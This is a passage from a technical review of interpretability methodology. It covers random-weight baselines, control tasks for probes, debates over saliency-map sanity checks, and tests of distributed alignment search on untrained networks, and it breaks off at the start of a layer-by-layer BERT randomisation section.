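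Zhang and Bowman then cut the probes' training data to 1%. Probes on the untrained network did worse than probes on any trained one, and worse even than a baseline that gives each word its most common label. They suspected that random states preserve the identity of neighbouring words, so a probe with enough examples can memorise the labels that go with particular combinations of words. In a direct test, probes recovered neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one, which supported this explanation. The gap between trained and random networks therefore depends partly on how much data the probe gets.

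Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the weights. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it keeps in every sentence. The assignment has no linguistic logic, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

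- A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0.
- An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

Real accuracy hardly distinguishes the two probes, but the MLP could have reached most of its score by memorising words.

Selectivity can also reveal learning that an accuracy comparison with a random network misses. Hewitt and Liang probed the second layer of ELMo, a language model, and an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. With an MLP probe, the untrained network was slightly more accurate, at 97.1% against 97.0%, but its selectivity was only 1.6, against 8.8 for the trained layer. The trained layer had made words harder to identify while keeping their parts of speech easy to read.

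*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on a control task need not come from the probe. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Hewitt and Liang use this gap to measure selectivity, so by their measure the method was the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible for the high score, it should be able to learn the random tags from any representation. The objection is a good one, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation still identifies the word, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation.

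Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, all 50 main probes scored higher than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

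### Probing experiments on randomised language models

The error behind the salmon scan was a failure to correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* first reproduces it in BERT, an older language model, with fully random weights. The paper summarises the activations for 300 film-review sentences along their main axes of variation and correlates each axis with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations fall below p = 0.05, but according to the paper, they probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are scores far above chance but no higher than a random network's. Three further experiments test for these. Each uses 20 random networks and tenfold cross-validation, in which the probe is always scored on data it wasn't trained on.

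| What the probe predicts | Data | What was random | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,000 sentences | All of BERT | None |
| Part of speech | 500 sentences | All of BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Place names | Blocks of Pythia-160m, with learned embeddings kept | Final layers |

In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, so a conventional analysis would have reported sentiment throughout the network. The random networks may well have succeeded because they still give each word a consistent vector. The average over a sentence then reflects which words it contains, and words like "terrible" reveal a good deal about a review. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, and with B = 20, a single random network that matches the trained model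 by chance is enough to push p above 0.05. BERT may therefore have learned sentiment, even though these probes give no good evidence of it.

The part-of-speech result is more encouraging, because the layers that passed are the ones where earlier work had also found the most syntactic information. Their advantage was much smaller against random networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The result also needs more random networks to be convincing. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p below about 0.004, and 20 random networks can't produce a p-value below about 0.048. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks, or could compare only the best layer of each network.

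The geography experiment shows why it can be worth keeping the trained embeddings. Before any block had processed them, they explained about 12% of the variance in the places' coordinates (R² ≈ 0.12), which is modest but about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random blocks made the coordinates harder to read out. Trained blocks did better than random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was ahead by about 25 standard deviations. If the embeddings had also been random, a researcher would have wrongly attributed the information they already contained to the blocks.

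### When the score is an intervention effect

None of these three experiments changes an activation, so they test what probes can decode rather than what the network uses. The p-value formula also works for a patch score or interchange intervention accuracy, but several parts of the design have to change.

The main difficulty is that a random network can't perform the task. Its raw effects will usually be tiny, so nearly any trained model will pass the comparison. The normalised patch score ignores scale, so it can make those tiny effects look large, and a trained model may then fail even when its result is sound. Heap and colleagues faced a similar choice with a common measure of reconstruction quality, which divides the harm from replacing activations with their reconstructions by the harm from replacing them with zeros. They conclude that the measure makes sense only for trained models,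 because a random network predicts text very badly whatever the researcher inserts. Reporting raw and normalised effects side by side is safest for a patching study. Researchers who keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly also need another way to choose prompts for the random networks, which answer correctly only by luck.

Effects can also be negative, so the researcher has to decide whether the test is one-sided. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how further training changes a language model's judgements, steers both forwards and backwards along each direction and takes half the difference between the two changes in output. Changes of +3 and −1 give an effect of 2. If both changes are +2, the effect is 0, because disruption that is the same both ways cancels out. The study then ranks the absolute effect among those of control directions, which makes the test two-sided,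 with a smallest possible p-value of 1/101. It also steers along the direction in which the model's own answers vary, as a positive control, because without one a researcher can't tell an absent effect from a broken set-up.

Rerunning the analysis now includes rerunning the intervention. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test directions that supposedly carry a cue towards one of several answer options. The first shuffles the options in the training data, fits a new direction in the usual way and intervenes with it. The second uses a random direction that matches the natural spread of the activations. The shuffled null was stricter. It keeps any effect of the fitting procedure, which the random direction doesn't go through.

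Arora and colleagues carried Hewitt and Liang's control tasks over to interventions in the same spirit. They searched for directions that switch a trained model's next word, for example from "he" to "she". In the control task, the search had to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead, which no learned grammar would call for. They measured effects as log odds-ratios, where 0 means no effect, and averaged them over 29 tasks. These are the results for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

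| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect, but much of that effect came from its ability to force arbitrary outputs. After correcting for this, the linear probe did better. Comparison with a random direction would not have revealed any of this, because choosing a random direction involves no search.

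### What a low p-value supports

A low p-value is evidence that the trained network's score doesn't come from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, and therefore that training affected the score. It doesn't show that the hypothesised mechanism is the reason.

If a patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt has a larger effect in the trained network than in 100 random networks, the researcher still can't tell whether the patch carried the city or the country, because random networks have learned neither. Larger activations after training could also contribute to the effect. To decide between these explanations, the researcher needs controls that remove one and leave the others in place, such as prompts about two cities in the same country.

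*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such artefacts "a low bar". It treats identifiability as the deeper problem and gives the example of a network with two redundant pathways, where several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Running more random networks would not help to choose between these circuits.

Some researchers would rather fix the methods than add statistical tests, because they think each failure has its own technical cause. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one case at a time. Its examples are probes with limited capacity, tests that erase information and measure the damage, cross-validated sparse autoencoders and random baselines. Recognising what these have in common would help researchers apply them consistently and see which problems remain. Others judge explanations purely by their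 usefulness, but the paper argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null or estimate of uncertainty. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

The reply is persuasive but incomplete, because a test can only reject a bad result, and someone still has to build a method that gives a better one. In practice, the test can help with that work. Hewitt and Liang used their control task to redesign the MLP probe, shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points.

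## Lessons from randomised weights in tests of saliency maps

The practice of randomising a network layer by layer comes from research on saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by its effect on a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. If a trained network and a random one give the same map, the map can't help find faults in the trained network. Other researchers soon disputed how to interpret the results, and some of their objections also apply to interventions.

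### The original test

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's layers one by one, from the output layer down, until every layer was random. At each step of this cascading randomisation, they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest as trained, with similar results. They tested Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing.

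Most of the methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the score for a class changes as a pixel changes.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Effect of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient itself | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Outline survives, signs do not |
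| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Outline survives, signs do not |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used four measures of similarity, and the verdict on a method depended on the measure. Two were Spearman correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, and the fourth measure compares the directions of edges. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and every measure except signed Spearman correlation still found some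 similarity. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Even GradCAM, which the paper counts as passing, kept about as high an SSIM on Inception v3 as the two guided methods.

Adebayo and colleagues explained why a random network can produce a recognisable outline by analysing a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby units that are active. In a uniform part of the image, these units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge only some are active, so the gradient changes there for almost any filter. A map from this network therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, which requires no learning.

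"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which keeps the training but removes the real task. The second network was trained until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in the network trained on shuffled labels.

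### Signs, zeros and the input image

The earliest objection, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), came before the final paper. It replied to a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, which had reported that integrated gradients barely changed on MNIST when the weights were randomised, with a Spearman correlation close to 1.

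Sundararajan and Taly traced this to the black background. Integrated gradients gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient between b and x

where x is the image and b is the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. In a simulation, two unrelated maps of positive scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 when they shared zeros at half their pixels. For large maps, the correlation is about 1 − (1 − p)³ / (1 − p³), where p is the share of common zeros. That gives 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8, so the background alone could account for nearly all of the reported similarity.

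When they left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity probably came from the image too. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. They stress that these results don't show that integrated gradients are trustworthy, only that the experiment had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

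The final paper reports both signed and absolute correlations, which settles most of the dispute about the numbers. The practical concern remains, because people looking at a saliency map can easily mistake the outline for evidence about the network.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that removing the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomised maps in an Inception network. In a text classifier, the maps changed under cascading randomisation with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that word vectors have less visible structure than images, and that positive and negative scores cancel when added up for each token.

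### The choice of task

MNIST has a further problem, because the digit is the only object in the image. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct map of the trained network would highlight it too. The two maps would then agree even if the method were perfect. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

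They designed tasks for which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided-backpropagation map was visibly different from the random network's.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
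- For photographs, they placed two images side by side and trained a network to classify only the one from a chosen group of categories. Given an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks. The evidence is mainly example maps rather than average scores, so it can't establish that the two methods are equally good, but it does show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they think this requirement may be too weak to help choose between methods.

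### When a good map should stay similar

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the cascade ranks saliency methods differently from occlusion, another common test. An occlusion test hides the regions with the highest scores in a map and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues ran both tests on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images, hiding regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods in the cascade but clearly better under occlusion.

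One reason for the discrepancy is that the cascade rewards noise. SSIM includes this factor, where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.5, while two unrelated patches give about 0. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

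Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If the output of φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output of the whole network, whatever g computes. A correct map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times another, and each feeds the next unit through a random weight drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. When the stronger one's contribution is positive, the weaker one's is at least as large only about 3% of the time. The regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output, even when all the layers above are random.

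Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes often remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed rather little, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

These arguments are strongest for the early steps of the cascade. They do less to explain why guided backpropagation's maps looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. The edge effect explains that result more naturally. Occlusion is also an imperfect benchmark, because blurring patches produces images unlike those the classifier trained on. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the cascade only to detect whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank methods by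 how much their maps change.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight-randomisation test. They recommended keeping signs where they carry meaning, scaling each map by its typical size rather than its extreme values, and either randomising from the input upwards or replacing all the weights at once. They also proposed two new versions of the test.

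The smooth model parameter randomisation test (smooth MPRT) averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient methods did worse under it, and the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another.

Efficient MPRT does away with the comparison of maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread across the bins. The result is the relative change after full randomisation:

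(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The test assumes that a random network should produce a more disordered map.

Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the original order. Hedström and colleagues also rated each test from 0 to 1 on how consistently it scored methods under small and large disturbances. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 settings, but often by a small margin, and no score exceeded 0.74. Every method's saliency maps changed to some extent under randomisation, so all the methods pass if the test requires only some dependence on the weights.

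Efficient MPRT's entropy measure avoids the bias towards noisy maps by ignoring where in the image the scores are. It would therefore record no change if all the pixel scores in a map were shuffled, which would destroy the map's meaning but leave the histogram of scores unchanged.

### Current use

The weight-randomisation check has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up variants of it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT, another variant, to test explanations of satellite and aerial images.

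Recent papers treat passing these checks as weaker evidence than the early debate might suggest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand. *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same view of checks on saliency maps for weather-forecasting models, and repeats full randomisation with five random seeds.

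Some recent tests still have older weaknesses. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier and finds that maps from a method called SplitLRP barely change, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. It cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic, a sensible caution because the trained convolutional layers below could explain much of the similarity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation between maps, so a map whose signs had all flipped would have a correlation of −1 and count as unchanged.

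The choice of measure can still reverse the result of a test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image model that produces its own saliency map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure, but the overlap between their top 10% of regions was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is more informative here because smooth maps of positive numbers have high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

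*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) is closest to the interventions in earlier sections because it searches for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. It reruns the whole search on fully randomised networks for 100 images. The original and new masks had a correlation of 0.278, and their selected regions overlapped by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The masks therefore depend on the weights, but these figures don't show how well the search succeeded on the random networks.

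*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also applies this principle beyond images, to systems that describe a language model's activations in words. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may sound convincing and still be wrong. The paper argues that a check must be able to refute the description, which requires comparing what the description predicts with the model's behaviour under intervention.

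### What carries over to interventions

A saliency test compares the explanations for a trained and a randomised network and counts a difference as success, whereas a control for an intervention checks whether the score is lower on the random network than on the trained one. Noise therefore helps a saliency method pass, but not an intervention. For example, a random direction had almost no effect in Arora and colleagues' trained models, so having almost no effect in a random network too would not help it pass.

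Comparing grids of patch scores instead of the scores themselves brings back both the noise problem and the problem of shared zeros. In a language model that reads from left to right, the clean and corrupted runs are identical at every position before the first changed word, so patching there gives exactly zero whatever the weights. If the change comes at the sixth of ten tokens, half the grid is zero in both networks. The two grids would then have a rank correlation of about 0.86 even if their remaining scores were positive and unrelated. A fair comparison should leave out the cells that the architecture forces to be zero.

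Preserved activations are a problem for both kinds of test. A transformer's residual stream is a chain of skip connections, so randomising only the upper blocks leaves a route from the trained lower blocks to the output. An intervention on a lower block may still score well, either because the method finds effects anywhere or because that block has learned something. Randomising every block and the embeddings removes this ambiguity. A patch that changes a very large activation will also tend to have a large effect through random upper layers, whatever that activation represents.

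The task can mislead an intervention study in the same way as a saliency study. If the input already separates the variable cleanly, as when a name always appears at the same position, a search may find a successful swap even in a network with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld's pair of tasks suggests a control. A researcher could train two networks on the same images, one to name the digit and one to name the added shape, and run the same search for a digit variable on both. A swap that changes the first network's answer as predicted should have no such effect on the second, because the shape doesn't depend on the digit.

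A random network can't perform the task, and training a network on shuffled labels could help with this problem. A network that has memorised shuffled labels performs its task on the training examples, and its weights have grown through training. If an intervention scores equally well on this network and on one trained with the real labels, the score is poor evidence that the second network learned the real rule.

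## Linear alignment search on networks with random weights

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the intervention. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and an optimiser searches for the part of the network's state that, when replaced, produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of locating an algorithm's variables inside language models in *MIB*. They found that DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. But because DAS optimises for success, it may also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, and several researchers have tested whether it does.

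### How the search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The hypothesised algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. The network has two hidden units, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

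h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

The base input, which the network is processing, is (0, 1), and the source input, which supplies the new value, is (1, 1). If the algorithm takes its first variable from the source, it computes 1 AND 1, so its counterfactual answer is "true". In the network, the base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28), so swapping h₁ produces (0.60, 0.94). These values add up to 1.54, and the network still answers "false", because neither hidden unit holds the first input by itself.

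DAS gets round this by rotating the states before the swap:

1. Run both inputs and record their states.
2. Multiply each state by a rotation matrix R. The right R here turns the states back by 20 degrees, to (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source.
3. Replace the base's coordinates in the chosen subspace with the source's. Replacing the first coordinate gives (1, 1).
4. Multiply by the inverse of R, which gives (0.60, 1.28), and run the rest of the network. The sum is now 1.88, so the network answers "true", as predicted.

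In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts from an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent, keeping the network's own weights frozen. The usual loss is

loss = −average of log p(counterfactual answer | base input, altered state)

The training loss falls as the network gives more probability to the answers that the algorithm predicts. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that come out as predicted. Grant and colleagues compute it on new pairs of inputs, which guards against a rotation that fits only its training pairs. The researcher still chooses the layer, the token position and, in the original version, the size of the subspace. Non-linear maps can replace the rotation, but they give the search much more freedom.

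Geiger and colleagues' main test used a network that compares two pairs of objects. It outputs "true" if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a trained network with 16 hidden units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. For a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near the chance level of 0.50.

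### Why a trained intervention needs the control more

Ordinary activation patching has no parameters to fit, so once the researcher has picked the prompts and the place to patch, the network determines the effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead chooses a subspace, from infinitely many, according to how patching it changes the output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out what this choice can do. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, here a logit difference, with respect to the state. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Patching only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

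e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If the researcher splits the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Some of these effects can be negative, so patching a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. For example, with output weights w = (2, −1) and a change in state Δ = (2, 3), patching the first coordinate changes the output by 4 and patching the second changes it by −3, so patching both changes it by 1.

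For a single pair of inputs, the best possible direction gives

largest effect = (w · Δ + |w||Δ|) / 2

which is about 4.5 in this example. In a wide random network, w and Δ will usually be close to perpendicular, because nothing has trained the output to depend on the difference between the inputs. Then w · Δ is near zero and a whole-state patch does almost nothing, but the best direction still has an effect of about |w||Δ| / 2. With many pairs the search has a harder job, since one direction has to work for all of them and accidental effects partly cancel. Even so, a positive effect after training the intervention is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

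The same thing inflates scores in trained models. On Arora and colleagues' CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect of switching the whole input. Across fourteen models, this reduced DAS's effect just before the output from far above that target to close to it. They conclude that the excess comes largely from the objective, though others have attributed it to pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs.

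They advise comparing every learned effect with a whole-state patch at the same place, which takes very little extra work. The comparison works less well for IIA, which measures only whether the answer matches the prediction, so a direction with three times the effect of the whole-state patch scores no higher if that patch already flips the answer.

### Wide networks that have learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained versions of their equality network. IIA stayed near chance in small networks and rose slowly as the hidden layer grew. Ming (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, reports an IIA of 0.64 for a hidden layer of 4,096 units, 256 times the width of the 16-dimensional input.

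Some of the increase probably comes from the size of the search. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free angles, which is 120 for 16 units and about 8.4 million for 4,096. For comparison, the standard training set for this task had 640,000 examples. Not all the angles matter, because rotating a subspace within itself doesn't change the swap, but a search over 4,096 units still has far more freedom to fit its data than a search over 16.

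A search is also more likely to find an alignment in a wide random layer. Each unit computes a random non-linear function of the input, and with thousands of units, some combination of them is likely to correlate with whether the first two objects match.

After a similar test on a random language model, the same five researchers suggested in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) that the causal structure DAS found there had arisen by chance, and that very large models may be more prone to this. On this view, DAS found a real property of the random network, which happens to respond to some swaps as the algorithm would. Ming calls the rise in IIA "already worrying" and asks whether BERT's 768-dimensional states leave enough room for spurious alignments.

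Both could be right, because a score of 0.64 in a network with 4,096 units doesn't undermine a score of 1.00 in one with 16. It would undermine a claim based on an IIA of 0.65 in a wide layer, even though 0.65 is well above 0.50. It is harder to say how wide is too wide for a language model, because its input is a whole text rather than a vector of 16 numbers.

### A random model with seven billion parameters

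Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. They used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions to swap. At their best locations, an algorithm that checks the amount against one limit reached an IIA of 0.90, and one that checks both limits reached 0.86. Algorithms that store the midpoint or the whole price range reached 0.70 and 0.72, respectively.

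They then ran the search on the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which got almost none of the questions right. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token whose state they altered. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%. Where IIA was near chance, the learned subspace shifted probability towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The search could also make the network favour "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with prices.

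DAS had therefore learned to produce the right kind of answer, but its answers were hardly ever right for a reason connected to the input. Comparing 69% with a chance level of 50% would not have revealed this.

Wu and colleagues put more weight on results under new conditions. For Alpaca, they changed the price limits, added irrelevant text before the prompt, or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was at least 0.83 in each case, while in the random model it fell to 0 on every robustness check. This is good evidence that the two alignments are different, since an alignment found by luck would not be expected to work beyond the inputs used to select it.

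IIA also fell to 0% when they applied the alignment to a second random LLaMA-7B. That result is less informative, because a rotation fitted to one set of random weights shouldn't work on another. A null distribution needs a fresh search on each network. The comparison with Alpaca was also uneven, because they searched seven layers of the trained model and only one of the random model.

The other baseline replaced the learned rotation in Alpaca with a random one. At one of the best locations, IIA dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. Like the random directions in CausalGym, a random rotation involves no search, so it can't show how much of the learned rotation's score the search created.

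### Training the search on arbitrary words

The control tasks in CausalGym also use "dog" and "give" as their arbitrary answers. On the real tasks, the base and source sentences call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". The effect of a swap is

effect = log [ (p(are) / p(is) after the swap) / (p(are) / p(is) before it) ]

For example, if the model gives "is" 80% and "are" 20%, and the swap reverses these, the odds of "are" rise sixteenfold, from 1/4 to 4, and the effect is log 16, or about 2.8. In the largest model, DAS's average effect of 9.95 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000.

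Selectivity, which subtracts the effect on the control task, changes with the size of the model:

| Parameters | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Linear-probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Nearly half of DAS's effect remains after the subtraction in the smallest model, but only a quarter remains in the largest. The larger models have wider states, so this is consistent with what Geiger and colleagues saw in random networks. However, the models also differ in depth and in how well they do the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

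The subtraction may also penalise DAS too much. To produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she", the search still needs a signal in the model's state that separates the two kinds of sentence. If DAS finds the model's real gender variable and maps it to "dog" and "give", the subtraction lowers its score for doing so.

Arora and colleagues also found a DAS effect at every checkpoint of their one-billion-parameter model, including the one with random initial weights. DAS and linear probes largely agreed on which parts of the sentence mattered most in each layer, though DAS gave larger effects throughout. The locations where DAS finds information are therefore more credible than the size of its scores.

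### The replication on BERT

Geiger and colleagues' second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "dog" in one and "animal" in the other. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for the relation between these words and one for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In the ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00.

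In a one-person project published on a blog, Ming repeated this experiment and added random-weight controls. The search used a 256-dimensional subspace, and Ming also tried smaller ones on the random network. Three runs on the trained model scored 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952, and the comparisons use the best run.

| Network | What the search aimed for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The algorithm's answers | 0.952 |
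| Random, 64 dimensions | The algorithm's answers | 0.360 |
| Random, 128 dimensions | The algorithm's answers | 0.385 |
| Random, 256 dimensions | The algorithm's answers | 0.393 |
| Trained | The same answers, shuffled | 0.507 |
| Trained | Answers based on two random binary variables | 0.503 |

Ming takes 0.50 as chance and concludes that DAS can't find meaningful alignments in a random network. But the random network's scores are suspiciously low, because a search optimised for success on a balanced choice between two answers should not score well below chance.

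A likely explanation is that the score is a macro-averaged F1 rather than the share of matching answers. F1 combines precision (how many of the network's "entails" answers are right) with recall (how many of the true entailments it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose half the examples are entailments and the network always outputs "entails". Its precision for that label is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.667. Its F1 for the label it never outputs is 0. The macro-averaged F1 is therefore 0.333, although its accuracy is 0.5.

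Ming's IIA figures appear to be F1 scores, although Ming describes IIA as a proportion of hits. This is an inference from the numbers, but they fit it well. Ming's score for task performance, which the write-up calls F1, is exactly 0.333 for the fully random network. A network that gave the less common of its two answers 8% of the time, regardless of the input, would score 0.393. One that gave both answers equally often, regardless of the target, would score 0.50, as the trained network does with shuffled answers and random variables.

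If this is right, the random BERT gives almost the same answer whatever DAS does to it. A swap can only insert values from another input, and a rotation cannot enlarge the difference between two states. If an untrained network's states barely differ and its output is biased towards one answer, no swap will change that answer. The low score is then a result of that bias, and gives little evidence about how freely the search can fit a random network.

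A fairer test would subtract the typical logit difference from the random network's output, so that the network gives each answer about half the time, and then repeat the search. It would also use more than one random BERT and report how often a swap changes the answer.

### Randomising BERT layer by layer

Ming also randomised the trained BERT from the output downwards and reran the search at each step. These are the main results:

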